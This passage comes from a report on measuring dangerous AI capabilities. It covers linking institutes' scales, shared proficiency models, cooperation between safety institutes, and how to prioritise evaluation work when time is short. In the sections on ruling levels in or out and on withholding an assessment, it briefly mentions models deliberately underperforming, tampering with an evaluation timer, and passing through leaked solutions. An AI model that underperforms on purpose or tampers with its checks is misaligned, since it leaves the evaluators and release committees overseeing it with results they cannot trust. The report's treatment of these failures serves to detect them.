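| Easy | −0.5 | −0.9 | 0.4 |
| Medium | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hard | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Mean | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.4 |

The same task is on average 0.4 higher on A's scale, so A adds 0.4 to any score from B. A model at 1.2 on B's scale is at 1.6 on A's. If A has set its cut for the capability level at 1.5, the model has reached the level. But if the institutes had used only the medium task, the shift would have been 0.3 and the model would have been at 1.5, exactly at the cut.

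Three anchors are too few to decide a case this close. The differences vary by about 0.1 around their mean, so the 95% confidence interval for the shift is roughly 0.15 to 0.65. The model could therefore be between 1.35 and 1.85 on A's scale. With seven anchors and the same spread, the margin of error would fall from about 0.25 to just under 0.1.

The model's own score is even less certain. In a Rasch test of *n* tasks, the standard error of an ability estimate is at least 2/√*n*, or about 0.45 for 20 tasks. The error in the link is smaller, but it shifts every score that A converts in the same direction, so A can't average it out by looking at more of B's results.

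Real anchors would also disagree more than these invented ones, because the institutes have to estimate the difficulties from models' results. By the same formula, an institute that ran 20 different models on an anchor task would estimate the task's difficulty with a standard error of at least 0.45. Running each model many times helps less than it would if the attempts were independent, because repeated attempts often have the same outcome. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data and found that when an AI attempted the same task repeatedly, all its attempts had the same outcome 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent.

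Without the anchors, evaluators who tested different models can't compare the difficulty of their tasks by the share of models that fail each one. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Science of AI Evaluation Requires Item-level Benchmark Data*, calculated difficulties this way for MMLU, a test of general knowledge, using 66 models from before November 2023, and for its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, using 72 models from after June 2024. They caution that the two sets of difficulties aren't comparable, because many MMLU-Pro questions look easy partly as a result of being answered by stronger models.

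Adding a constant also assumes that a unit is the same size on both scales. That assumption is worth checking, because Costa compared METR's old and new task suites and found a slope of about 1.2 instead of 1. With that slope and the same anchors, B's score of 1.2 would become 1.84 on A's scale instead of 1.6.

### Scales that already exist

CAISI, the US government's testing centre, already reports results on a scale of this kind. In April 2026 it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, on benchmarks from five fields and put it about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI based the scale on item response theory, the family of methods that includes the Rasch model, and each 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a given task. In Rasch units, 200 points is about 1.1, so the difference of 0.1 that mattered in the example would be about 18 points. CAISI has since made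 a similar comparison for another Chinese model, GLM-5.2. These comparisons cover overall capability, so they can show which of two models is ahead but not whether either has reached a particular dangerous level.

The Epoch Capabilities Index has the same limitation. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) describes how Ho and colleagues (2025) combined results from 38 benchmarks and 179 models on a single scale. The index isn't tied to anything outside the tests, which, according to Nguyen and Fithian, lets it combine so many benchmarks but makes the number harder to interpret. No score on the index means "three days of unaided engineering". Evaluators could look for one by checking the scores of models that pass a three-day test, but they would need results from several such models, and by then the score would no longer give much warning.

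METR's time horizon is easier to interpret because its unit is human working time. Statistically it is close to a Rasch model in which a task's difficulty depends on how long people take. If *t* is that time in minutes, METR's method assumes that

log(*P*/(1 − *P*)) = *α* − *β* log₂(*t*)

where *α* reflects the AI's ability and *β* how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Each doubling of the time therefore adds the same amount to the difficulty, and the 50% time horizon is 2^(*α*/*β*) minutes.

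Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, replaced this straight line with a flexible curve and fitted it to METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs. The curve was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A 30-minute task is therefore barely harder for an AI than a 3-minute one, while a 5-hour task is much harder than a 30-minute one, although the time people take rises tenfold in both cases. Two evaluators who treated every tenfold increase in the time horizon as equal progress would misjudge many of the older models.

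The new method predicted results on held-out tasks better than the straight line on all 12 measures, although for most individual AIs the improvement was within the margin of error. The gains came mainly from AIs with time horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For the strongest AIs, the two methods gave nearly the same results, so the criticism does little to weaken the time horizon as a scale for a three-day level. It is less certain that the scale will hold in the future. METR's tasks go up to about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that longer tasks will fit the straight line.

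They also found that their own estimates of each AI's ability, rescaled but not converted to human time, almost exactly matched METR's published values (*R*² = 0.996). This should reassure people who want to use METR's results as a common scale, because METR's numbers seem to track ability well even where the human times attached to them are misleading.

Human time may not work as a unit outside software. Nguyen and Fithian mention that METR found only a weak relationship between human time and AI success on tasks about understanding videos. Mertens and colleagues (2026) found a similar result across a broad range of paid work. Biologists and AI evaluators would have to check how human time relates to AI success on laboratory tasks before they set a biological capability level in hours.

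Another way to get a common scale is to rate the tasks themselves. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou et al., 2025) provides rubrics for 18 scales, each of which rates a task's demand for something such as reasoning or specialised knowledge. A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. Institutes could share the rubrics and keep their tasks private, which is an advantage for hazardous subjects. However, a language model did the rating. If it misrates the expertise a virology task needs, every institute that uses it will make the same mistake.

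Governments can use a simpler set of definitions, the AI Capability Indicators, which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published in 2025. The indicators describe five levels for each of nine abilities, including language, problem-solving and social interaction, relative to human performance. They could help officials in different countries use terms consistently. But the indicators are too broad for release decisions, and none of the nine abilities is specific to cyberattacks or biological weapons.

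### One ability or several?

A single scale works only if one number describes a model's ability well enough. Zhu tested this with 12 benchmarks from a July 2026 snapshot of a leaderboard run by the company Artificial Analysis. Four of the benchmarks imitate paid professional work or work with tools. The main analysis used the 96 model configurations with scores on all 12, where a configuration is a model with a particular setting, such as how long it may reason.

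Zhu used factor analysis, a method for finding a small number of hidden abilities that could explain why benchmark scores rise and fall together. Zhu found only one such ability using a rule chosen in advance. Even when Zhu forced the analysis to produce three, the first accounted for 74.5% of the variation the benchmarks shared.

Zhu then removed one benchmark at a time and tried to predict its scores from the other 11. For the four work benchmarks, a simple average of the other scores explained about 77% of the variation between models, and describing each model by three abilities explained about 81%. The improvement was small but unlikely to be due to chance. It appeared with the linear prediction methods, which fitted best, but the simple average did better with methods based on decision trees. So one number explains most of the variation between models on these benchmarks, but it probably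 leaves out something useful.

Zhu cites other researchers who reached different counts. Burnell and colleagues (2023) found three abilities in 29 language models, and Maimon and colleagues (2026) found eight in 60. The count depends partly on the rule for deciding when to stop adding abilities, so arguing about the exact number probably won't help evaluators much.

What the dominant ability represents matters more. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that it is often a stand-in for model size, because larger models tend to do better at everything. Kearns proposes a statistical model that separates size from ability and reports that it predicts scores on new benchmarks more accurately than statistical models based only on size trends. Developers hadn't published the sizes of most models on Zhu's newer leaderboard, so Zhu adjusted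 for release date instead. The dominant ability's share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the data were also compatible with no fall.

A safety institute usually compares a new model with others from the same few months. These differ less in size and date than the models on a leaderboard that covers years of progress, so the specific abilities could matter more. A developer might also train a model heavily on biology, which could make it much more dangerous in a laboratory without changing its overall score much. None of Zhu's benchmarks tests a dangerous capability, so the study can't show how often that happens.

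The safest shared proficiency model would probably have one general ability and a separate ability for each dangerous field. Institutes could use the general score to decide which models need close attention, and could set the cut scores for capability levels on the separate scales. They would need anchor tasks for every field, which is more work than linking a single overall scale.

### What evaluators already share

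Developers have agreed on some common terms. The Frontier Model Forum describes three types of assessment its members use. A relative capability assessment compares a new model with one a developer has already judged. A bottleneck assessment tests a skill that experts think stands between a would-be attacker and serious harm. In a threat simulation, people carry out a large part of an attack scenario under safe conditions, with and without the model.

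A common scale would help most with relative assessments. If a developer wants to show that its new model is weaker than one another developer released safely, it needs scores that are comparable between companies. The Forum recommends consistent prompts and checks for leaked answers for these comparisons, and it acknowledges that benchmarks are hard to standardise across test settings.

Governments have gone further in testing together. Their network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

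In the first joint exercise of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, members tested the same model on two software platforms, Moonshot and Inspect, to help make the tools work together. They also documented their methods to discuss how differences in method affected the results. The second exercise examined whether models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led it, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The third was about AI agents, which is closer to what most capability levels require. UK AISI names participants from nine of the ten members, all except the United States.

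The network completed its first guidance document in July 2026. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tells evaluators to always use the same scoring criteria, rubrics and graders when they compare models. It lets them vary the prompts and settings if they want to know what each model can do at its best. This division makes sense for capability levels, since a prompt that suits one model may hide another's ability.

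However, the guidance is for evaluators who use existing automated tests, so it doesn't cover how to build a test or interpret the results. It also excludes tests of agents, expert assessments and studies of how much a model helps people. A committee that has to decide whether a model can do three days of engineering work would get little direct help from it. The members plan to work on agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

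The United States and the United Kingdom have also signed a deal to share information and develop evaluations jointly, according to The Logic, a Canadian news outlet. In late 2024 their institutes published joint reports on tests of an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and of OpenAI's o1. In 2026 the two institutes tested Claude Opus 4.6 for different risks. Dividing the risks this way saves time and doesn't require a common scale, but neither institute can check the other's results.

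Researchers outside government are building shared records of test results. Jiang and colleagues' OpenEval holds more than 225,000 questions from 64 datasets, with over 8 million scored responses. Linking requires data like this, which shows how each of many models did on the same question.

Individual responses can also show what a test actually measures. Jiang and colleagues analysed 1,000 questions from a test of basic deduction, in which a model reads statements such as "Wolves are afraid of mice" and "Emily is a wolf" and has to work out what Emily is afraid of. The questions fell into three groups, largely according to which animal was the correct answer. Models' scores therefore depended on which animals they tended to pick as well as on their ability to reason. Two institutes that shared only total scores could not have noticed this.

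The second project, *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), collected about 102,000 published results on 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. For 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result, so there was no second evaluator's result to compare it with.

Where different organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 groups (51.9%). Among all combinations with more than one reporting party, the share was only 7.2%. The 5% threshold ignores chance variation, so some of these differences may be due to chance. Evaluators often can't find out why two scores differ, because 96.5% of results lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test. For agent benchmarks, none of the results included the evaluation plan and the limits on the run.

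Reuel and colleagues also compared developers with outside evaluators on 180 combinations both had reported. The outside evaluators disclosed 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers disclosed none. An institute that wanted to link its scale to a developer's would have to ask the developer for these settings privately. Publishing the token limit and temperature (a setting that controls how random the model's answers are) would take a developer a few minutes, so this is probably the easiest improvement.

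### Different thresholds

Developers can share a proficiency model even though each chooses its own dangerous capabilities and its own levels. They can use the same scale and set different thresholds on it, much as countries measure blood alcohol in the same units but set different limits for drivers. One developer could require stronger security at 1.5 on that scale, and a more cautious one could require it at 1.0.

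A shared model works only if the developers mean the same ability. Anthropic's level for automated AI research depends on how much faster research progresses, so no score on engineering tasks can be converted into it. Engineering skill is still part of the evidence, and institutes could share a scale for it. They would have to tell committees clearly that this scale alone doesn't decide whether a model has reached the level.

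### Secret and hazardous tasks

Institutes can't publish a task that shows how to get past a difficult step in making a weapon. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, advises being open about purpose, methods and uncertainty but withholding details that could enable misuse or spoil the test. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) similarly proposes that the British and American institutes share some kinds of information with the network, keep others to themselves and decide the rest case by case.

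Institutes can link their scales by sharing anchor tasks only with the institutes that use them, and they can publish the shift between scales without publishing the tasks. If even that is too risky, they can link the scales without sharing any tasks, by each testing the same released models on their own private tasks and comparing the ability estimates.

This is much less precise, though. With 20 tasks at each institute, the difference between one model's two scores has a standard error of at least 0.63. The institutes would need at least 40 models to reduce the standard error of the average shift to 0.1. With 100 tasks each, they would need at least eight. So they could do this with large sets of short questions but not with a handful of three-day tasks.

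The institutes also have to prompt the models about equally well. The link corrects for B's setup if it lowers every model's score by the same amount, but if the setup suits one company's models and not another's, the link will be wrong for both.

Jiang and colleagues would prefer more openness. They acknowledge that publishing test questions can put the answers into training data, but argue that detailed records help researchers detect this. Their argument is fair for general benchmarks but weaker for dangerous capabilities, because detecting a leak doesn't make the task usable again, and the published task may help an attacker.

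### Rivalry between companies

A developer that gives its best tests to a competitor gives away thousands of hours of work. The competitor might also train on the tasks, even by accident. Outside evaluators have similar worries about the companies whose models they test. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that both model owners and evaluators need privacy, and that current methods protect evaluators especially poorly.

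One solution is for a government institute to keep the anchor tasks and run them on every company's models. Each company would learn only its own result and could keep its other tests private. Companies would also benefit, because a common scale would make it harder for a rival to look safe by choosing an easy test. But the institute would need access to the models, which companies currently give voluntarily.

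A leaked anchor task can distort the link. Suppose the hard task in the example leaks after A has measured its difficulty. B then tests newer models that have seen the answer, and the task's difficulty on B's scale drops from 0.8 to −0.1. The three differences are now 0.4, 0.3 and 1.4, and their mean rises to 0.7. A model at 1.0 on B's scale would convert to 1.7 instead of 1.4 and appear to have reached a level it hasn't.

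The institutes could use the median difference, which would still be 0.4. They would also see that one task's difference was far from the other two. With only one anchor task, they couldn't detect such a discrepancy, which is another reason to use several.

### When everyone shares the same mistake

Institutes that design their own tests can catch each other's errors. If three institutes each have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous capability, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.1%. If they all use the same tasks and the mistake is in the tasks, the chance could be as high as 10%. The shared result might also look more convincing than it should, because three institutes would appear to have confirmed it.

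They can limit this risk by sharing only some of the tasks. With five anchors in a test of 20, each institute would still have 15 tasks that the others hadn't written. Each institute should also report its results on those 15 tasks separately, so that a committee can see whether the institutes still agree without the anchors.

Writing private tasks doesn't protect institutes from a mistake in a shared definition. If every institute believes that laboratory skill is the main obstacle to making a weapon, and the real obstacle is getting the materials, they will all write tasks about the wrong thing. More tasks and better anchors wouldn't reveal the problem. The network could ask one member to work out its own threat model before reading the shared one. Domain modeling for the three-day level would take about 300 hours by the earlier estimate, which is fairly little work for an independent check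 on a definition that ten members might use.

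## Which parts of the design should be kept when only days or weeks are available?

Evaluators who are short of time should keep the parts of the design where a mistake could change the decision and more of the same testing wouldn't reveal it. The written claim and the elicitation are therefore the most important to keep, and the statistical model is the least. The priority of the other parts depends partly on whether the evaluators want to rule out a capability level or show that a model has reached it.

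### Where the rule comes from

The phrase "leverage points" in ECD comes from *Leverage Points for Improving Educational Assessment* (Mislevy, Steinberg and colleagues, 2003). It refers to places where advances in psychology and technology could improve tests, such as automatic scoring of complex work. The paper isn't about deadlines, but it ends with advice for people who lack the resources to build the test they want. Designers who know how they would build the ideal test can judge more easily what they can learn from an existing test and what it misses. They may then save enough money to collect extra data on the missing parts.

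*Threats to the Valid Use of Assessments* (Crooks, Kane and Cohen, 1996) comes closer to a rule for working to a deadline. It describes a test as a chain of eight links: giving the tasks, scoring them, combining the scores, generalizing to similar tasks, extrapolating to everything the claim covers, judging the performance, making a decision, and the effects of that decision. It argues that the weakest link limits validity, so testers gain nothing by strengthening the others. It also warns that testers tend to work on the links they can study with statistics, because the rest require judgement.

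Strengthening the wrong link can do harm. If an institute replaces its 20 engineering tasks with 200 short coding puzzles, its scores will be more precise, but they will be weaker evidence of a model's ability to do three days of engineering.

Suppose a model can solve 65% of a set of tasks with good elicitation, but the evaluators' setup brings out only 50%. With 40 independent tasks, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5/40), or 7.9 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval is about 34–66%, which just includes the true value of 65%. With 80 tasks, the standard error falls to 5.6 points and the interval narrows to 39–61%, which excludes the true value. Doubling the number of tasks makes the estimate more precise but leaves the 15-point shortfall from weak elicitation unchanged.

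The typical error, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squares of the two kinds of error, is 17.0 points with 40 tasks and 16.0 with 80. Keeping 40 tasks and halving the elicitation shortfall would reduce it to 10.9.

*Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) doesn't treat validity as a weakest-link problem, but multiplies the validity of three stages of an agent evaluation: making the tasks, simulating users, and judging the results. If these stages lose 30%, 20% and 25% of the valid signal, at most 42% is left. Improving the weakest stage by 10 percentage points raises the total to 48%, and improving the strongest by the same amount raises it to about 47%, so it hardly matters which stage evaluators improve first. But Caban presents the formula as a heuristic, and it assumes that the stages fail independently. When one error is much larger than the rest, as in the elicitation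 example, the weakest-link advice is more accurate.

Evaluators should also consider what they can repair after their access ends. Mislevy and Steinberg's group point out that testers can apply different evidence rules to the same piece of work. If evaluators save the model's code, logs and settings, they can score the attempts again a month later, but they can't try a better scaffold without access to the model.

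### Seven steps in order of priority

The table ranks the steps for a team that already has some finished tasks. The ranking is a judgement based on the reasoning above, and nobody has tested it.

| Priority | Step | What goes wrong if it is thin | Would more runs reveal it? | Can evaluators repair it after access ends? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claim and decision rule | The scores answer a question the committee didn't ask | No | Only by narrowing the claim |
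| 2 | Elicitation | A capable model looks weak | No | No |
| 3 | Task coverage | Skill at one kind of job passes for skill at all of them | No | Only by narrowing the claim |
| 4 | Evidence rule | A success or failure has another explanation | Rarely | Partly, if the logs recorded the right actions |
| 5 | Scoring | Good work fails or bad work passes | Rarely | Yes, if they saved the work |
| 6 | Assembly | There are too few tasks to decide | Yes | No, but the result is visibly "undetermined" |
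| 7 | Statistical model | The probability is somewhat wrong | Partly | Yes, from the saved scores |

The claim comes first because stating it takes little time and everything else depends on it. Mislevy, Wilson and colleagues (2002) write in *Psychometric Principles in Student Assessment* that the first question about any evidence is "evidence about what?" Crooks and colleagues advise planners to work backwards through their chain, starting with the decision and its effects. For a capability test, this means finding out what the developer will do with each possible result, which evaluators could settle with the release committee in an afternoon. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some safety frameworks specify the safeguards a model needs once it reaches a given level, while others call for a further assessment of the risk that remains with safeguards in place.

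Evaluators should also write down the scoring criteria and how they will analyze the results before they see any. The Forum notes that this helps prevent later changes to the criteria, but is sometimes undesirable because evaluators often discover flaws in a test only while running it. A dated note explaining each change would solve most of that problem.

For elicitation, evaluators need a few tasks that aren't in the test. If they tune the prompts and tools on the test tasks, they can overestimate the model, so UK AISI keeps the two sets separate. Retired or leaked tasks are good enough for choosing between scaffolds. The Forum recommends distinguishing easily fixed problems, such as a poor prompt or a broken tool, from limits that a determined user couldn't get around. Evaluators with one day for elicitation should look for the easy problems first, since any competent user would fix those.

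Covering every kind of job matters more than the number of tasks. UK AISI has found that a model's performance can vary greatly between areas of cybersecurity, so a low score in one area doesn't show that the model would be little help in another. The three-day test has 20 tasks, five from each of four kinds of job. With the correlation of 0.5 assumed earlier, they give about as much information as 6.7 independent tasks. Cutting the test by 40%, to three tasks of each kind, lowers that figure only to 6.0, but using 12 tasks from just two kinds would lower it to 3.4.

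When time is short, evaluators working on the evidence rule mainly need to list the rival explanations and check that the logs will record enough to distinguish them. For example, if the software doesn't log changes to the timer, nobody can find out later whether the model tampered with it.

The statistical model can be very simple. Mislevy and Steinberg's group thinks a single variable may be enough for a test that only needs to support a pass/fail decision. A tutoring system needs a more detailed model because it tells students what to work on next. For a release decision, counting successes and applying the probability calculation from the three-day example should usually be enough. If a statistician later thinks the tasks weren't independent, she can redo the calculation in an hour.

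### How much checking does the scoring need?

Scoring ranks in the middle because evaluators can fix it from saved work, but they must do so before the committee decides. Caban surveyed 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and found that 26 reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement between scorers. He chose the papers to illustrate different kinds of failure, so the share in the whole field could be quite different.

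The correction matters most when nearly all the attempts have the same outcome. Suppose an expert passes 4 of 20 attempts, and a faulty scoring program fails all 20. They agree on 16 attempts, or 80%, but the program has learned nothing about the work. Cohen's kappa, a common measure for two scorers, is

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance)/(1 − agreement expected by chance)

Here the agreement expected by chance is also 80%, so kappa is 0.

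Caban cites Gurram's measurements of how closely automatic scorers agree with human scorers. A program that searched for particular text in an agent's answer had a kappa of 0.049, a single language model had 0.567, and a group of three had 0.432. Two people had a kappa of 0.835 with each other. Caban proposes a minimum of 0.80 for scoring that decides whether a system is deployed, which the people would narrowly meet and none of these automatic scorers would. The threshold is his own proposal, though, and Gurram's preprint covers one setting.

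Evaluators can't establish that kind of reliability within a short window. If two engineers score 20 attempts, each passing half, and disagree on two, kappa is 0.80, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.54 to nearly 1. Reducing the margin of error to 0.1 would take roughly 140 attempts. The team should therefore measure agreement in advance, on logs from earlier models, and use the window to check the attempts that could change the result.

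Caban's survey suggests how to divide this work between people and AI. He and three language models each coded all 55 papers. They agreed well on which statistic a paper reported (0.834 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement among several scorers), but much less on whether the statistic suited the study (0.536). A language model could probably check whether a log contains a human message after the brief, while an engineer judges whether the repair is sound. The evaluators should still check the model's evidence, using a text search to catch made-up quotations. When Caban's AI raters had to quote the sentence that supported their answer, 8–10% of the quotations weren't in the paper.

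### Ruling out and ruling in

A poor setup may explain why a model failed, but a model that succeeds despite one has still succeeded. A flaw can therefore invalidate a finding of "not reached" without affecting a finding of "reached", or the reverse.

| Flaw in the test | Effect on "not reached" | Effect on "reached" |
|---|---|---|
| Weak elicitation | Could make it wrong | None |
| Deliberate underperformance by the model | Could make it wrong | None |
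| Scoring that rejects good work | Could make it wrong | None |
| Solutions in the training data | None | Could make it wrong |
| Scoring that accepts bad work | None | Could make it wrong |
| Tasks easier than the level | None; failing them is stronger evidence | Could make it wrong |

Evaluators can show that a model has reached a level with just one setup in which it succeeds, provided that the tasks are as hard as the level requires and the successes are real. Ruling the level out requires a claim about every setup that a realistic user might find. Evaluators can't try them all, so a finding of "not reached" always depends on a judgement about how much effort was enough.

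The Frontier Model Forum suggests basing that judgement on what the relevant attackers could do with their resources. It also recommends either allowing for later improvements in technique or treating the result as valid for a limited time, because people often find better prompts and tools within months of a release. Evaluators could give each "not reached" result an expiry date.

Evaluators can also use this difference to decide which logs to read first. If they expect to rule the level out, they should start with the failures and look for broken tools and good work that the scoring program rejected. If they expect to report "reached", they should start with the successes and look for cheating and leaked solutions.

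For some dangers, evaluators can rule out a level with a bottleneck assessment, which only has to show that the model lacks one necessary skill. This saves a lot of testing but relies heavily on the threat model. The Forum warns that experts may have identified the wrong bottleneck, that an attacker could combine two models with different strengths, and that a model that fails today might pass with tools released later. Evaluators can't check the threat model in a three-day window, so they have to check it beforehand.

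### Quick screens and deeper studies

Two-stage testing uses the same difference. Evaluators give every model a quick screen that can rule the level out, and study a model in depth only if the screen doesn't rule it out. UK AISI's tiers, described earlier, work roughly like this. The Forum says relative assessments can take only days, while bottleneck assessments take a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if the first findings are worrying.

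Suppose a screen takes 6 expert-days and a deeper study takes 60. Out of 100 models, 20 have reached the level. The screen flags 19 of those and 24 of the 80 that haven't. The evaluators then do 43 deeper studies instead of 100, and the total, including the screening, falls from 6,000 expert-days to 3,180. The deeper studies can clear most of the 24 false alarms. But nobody studies the one dangerous model that the screen missed, so the second stage can't make up for an insensitive screen.

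Evaluators can make the screen more sensitive by using tasks that are easier than the level being tested, which leaves some room for poor elicitation. For example, a model that has just reached the three-day level might succeed on 55% of three-day tasks and 70% of eight-hour tasks, but lose 15 percentage points on both because of the evaluators' setup. If the evaluators rule the level out at 6 or fewer successes in 20 tasks, they will wrongly rule it out about 25% of the time with three-day tasks and about 2% of the time with eight-hour tasks.

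The drawback is more false alarms. If a model solves 20% of eight-hour tasks, the screen would rule it out about 91% of the time. A model that solves 45% of them would probably still be far from the three-day level, but the screen would rule it out only 13% of the time and would otherwise send it to a deeper study.

UK AISI says it is still an open question how well quick tests can stand in for slower ones, and when they miss something. Evaluators can get some idea by running a new quick test on older models that have already been through a full study. They should also investigate surprisingly low scores, which, according to the Forum, can mean that the setup is faulty or that the model is deliberately underperforming.

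A relative capability assessment can also serve as a screen. A new model can pass if it is weaker than a safe model. It can also pass if it is about as capable as a model that is safe with particular safeguards, as long as the new model will have the same safeguards.

These comparisons are efficient because both models do the same tasks. Suppose the old model solves 60 of 100 tasks and the new one solves 50. If the evaluators had given each model different tasks, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about −4 to 24 points, so they couldn't be sure the new model was weaker. Now suppose both models did the same tasks, with 15 solved only by the old model, 5 solved only by the new one, and the same result on the other 80. The interval is then about 1 to 19 points. An elicitation shortfall cancels out if it affects both models equally, but not if the prompts suit the old model better.

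The Forum sets some limits on this method. As a model gets close to a dangerous level, small benchmark gains could represent real progress towards it, so the comparison becomes less reliable. A model may also have a new ability that the old benchmarks don't measure. For example, a model that can watch a video of someone's laboratory work and correct their mistakes may need a separate test even if its biology scores are lower.

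### Plans for three days, two weeks and four weeks

In the plans below, the evaluators are three engineers and one test designer. They already have 20 eight-hour tasks, the 20 three-day tasks with human baselines, and a few retired tasks for elicitation. They and the developer's committee have agreed on the claim and the decision rule.

With three days, the engineers spend the first day confirming which checkpoint they have and comparing two scaffolds on the retired tasks. That evening they start the 20 eight-hour tasks with the better scaffold. At 5 million tokens per attempt and a limit of 100,000 tokens a minute, the runs take about 17 hours, so the last results arrive the next morning. The engineers then have 48 working hours left between them. Reading a failed attempt takes about two hours, so they need about 40 hours if the model fails every task. The designer writes the report. There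 is no time to start again, so if the developer replaces the checkpoint on the second day, the results apply only to the old one.

With two weeks, the engineers have 240 hours. They can spend 72 on elicitation and up to 40 on the eight-hour screen. If the screen doesn't rule out the three-day level, they run the three-day tasks, and two engineers read each attempt, which takes 80 hours. That leaves 48 hours, or two days of work for the whole group, to handle a bug or a late checkpoint. A low access limit could delay the work further. If each three-day attempt used 32 million tokens, the runs would take about 11 hours at 1 million tokens a minute, but more than four days at 100,000. The evaluators should get the higher limit in writing before they start.

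With four weeks, the team can do a complete second run. One engineer can also work on elicitation without seeing what the others have tried, which helps estimate how much the first setup missed. If the developer permits it, the team can retrain a copy of the model on the retired tasks and see whether its scores jump. A large jump after very little training would suggest that the model already had the ability and wasn't showing it. The extra two weeks mostly strengthen a finding of "not reached", because if the model solved 16 of the three-day tasks in the second week and the engineers found no cheating, the team already had good evidence for "reached".

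| Time | What the evaluators do | What they leave out | Strongest claim they can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three days | Two scaffolds; 20 eight-hour tasks; one engineer reads each failure | Three-day tasks, double scoring, a second run | "The model fails at least half of eight-hour tasks with the better of two setups, so it has probably not reached the three-day level" |
| Two weeks | Three days of elicitation; the screen, then the three-day tasks if needed; two engineers read each three-day attempt | Independent elicitation, a full second run | "The model has reached the three-day level", or "it has not reached it with the setups we tried" |
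| Four weeks | Independent elicitation, retraining if allowed, a full second run | Trials with people, new human baselines | "The model has not reached the three-day level, even after independent attempts to bring out the ability", with an expiry date |

If the three-day tasks aren't ready beforehand, even four weeks won't be enough to support a claim of "reached". In the earlier estimate, eight engineers needed six weeks for the baselines alone. The team could use the extra time to improve elicitation for its eight-hour screen, but it would still be testing a weaker claim.

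None of the plans supports a claim about how much a model helps novices. The Forum says threat simulations with people are extremely resource-intensive and suggests developers may do best to run them periodically instead of for every release.

### When evaluators should report no assessment

Sometimes the honest result is that the evaluators couldn't assess the model, as Apollo Research decided with Claude Opus 4.6. This differs from "undetermined", which can come from a test that worked. The committee learns something when a model solves 10 of 20 sound tasks, but if a broken tool affected an unknown number of attempts, the committee knows no more than it did before the test.

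Reporting a score anyway can lead to a harmful decision. Suppose the committee thinks there is a 20% chance that the model has reached the level. It then receives a result of "not reached", which it believes the test would give for only 5% of models that have reached the level and nearly all of those that haven't. By Bayes' rule, its estimate falls to about 1%. But if the test can't distinguish the two kinds of model, the estimate should stay at 20%. Under the earlier assumption that a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the committee should add safeguards whenever its estimate is above 10%, so relying on this result would lead it to leave out safeguards it should have added.

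A blank report can be useful to a committee that has to decide within days if developers and evaluators have agreed in advance what happens next. The Forum mentions that developers can put in place safeguards that would be sufficient for any likely result, and finish the assessment while the model is available to a limited group. Without such an agreement, a developer that gives evaluators too little time gets no bad news and can release the model anyway.

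Evaluators should decide beforehand what would make them withhold an assessment. It might be reasonable to withhold one if they never received the final checkpoint, if the access limit kept them from finishing most of the runs, or if they can't rule out another explanation for most of the results. They can still publish what they observed, such as a log in which the model tampered with the timer, without drawing a conclusion about the level.

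### The case for broad, fast testing

Evaluators with only three days might learn more by trying hundreds of quick tasks in many fields and letting experts explore than by carefully testing one claim. ECD helps designers find what they are looking for, but a new model may be dangerous in a way nobody has thought of. UK AISI's experts explore more openly in one kind of red teaming, where they give the model a broad goal, such as making a lot of money, and see how far it gets.

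Quick tests of many areas can be more likely to find a dangerous ability than thorough tests of a few. Suppose there are 100 areas in which a model could be dangerous, and it is unexpectedly good at two of them. Evaluators who pick four areas at random and test them perfectly have about an 8% chance of including at least one of the two. Evaluators who give all 100 areas a quick test that detects a dangerous ability only half the time have a 75% chance of finding at least one.

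But designers don't pick areas at random. If their threat models are good, the four areas they choose will be the ones where a dangerous ability would matter most. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the quick tests would also raise about five false alarms across the 98 harmless areas, compared with one real finding on average, and someone would have to investigate all of them. If the quick tests find nothing, the committee still can't rule out a dangerous ability, because the tests would miss both dangerous areas 25% of the time.

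Broad testing is therefore good for finding dangerous abilities, but it is poor evidence that a model lacks them. It is most useful when the threat models are likely to be out of date, for example because a model can use a new kind of tool. Evaluators could give one engineer the first day of a two-week window to explore freely, and treat anything she finds as a lead. If the model does something alarming, they can check the log for cheating and repeat the task. If she finds nothing, they shouldn't count that towards "not reached".
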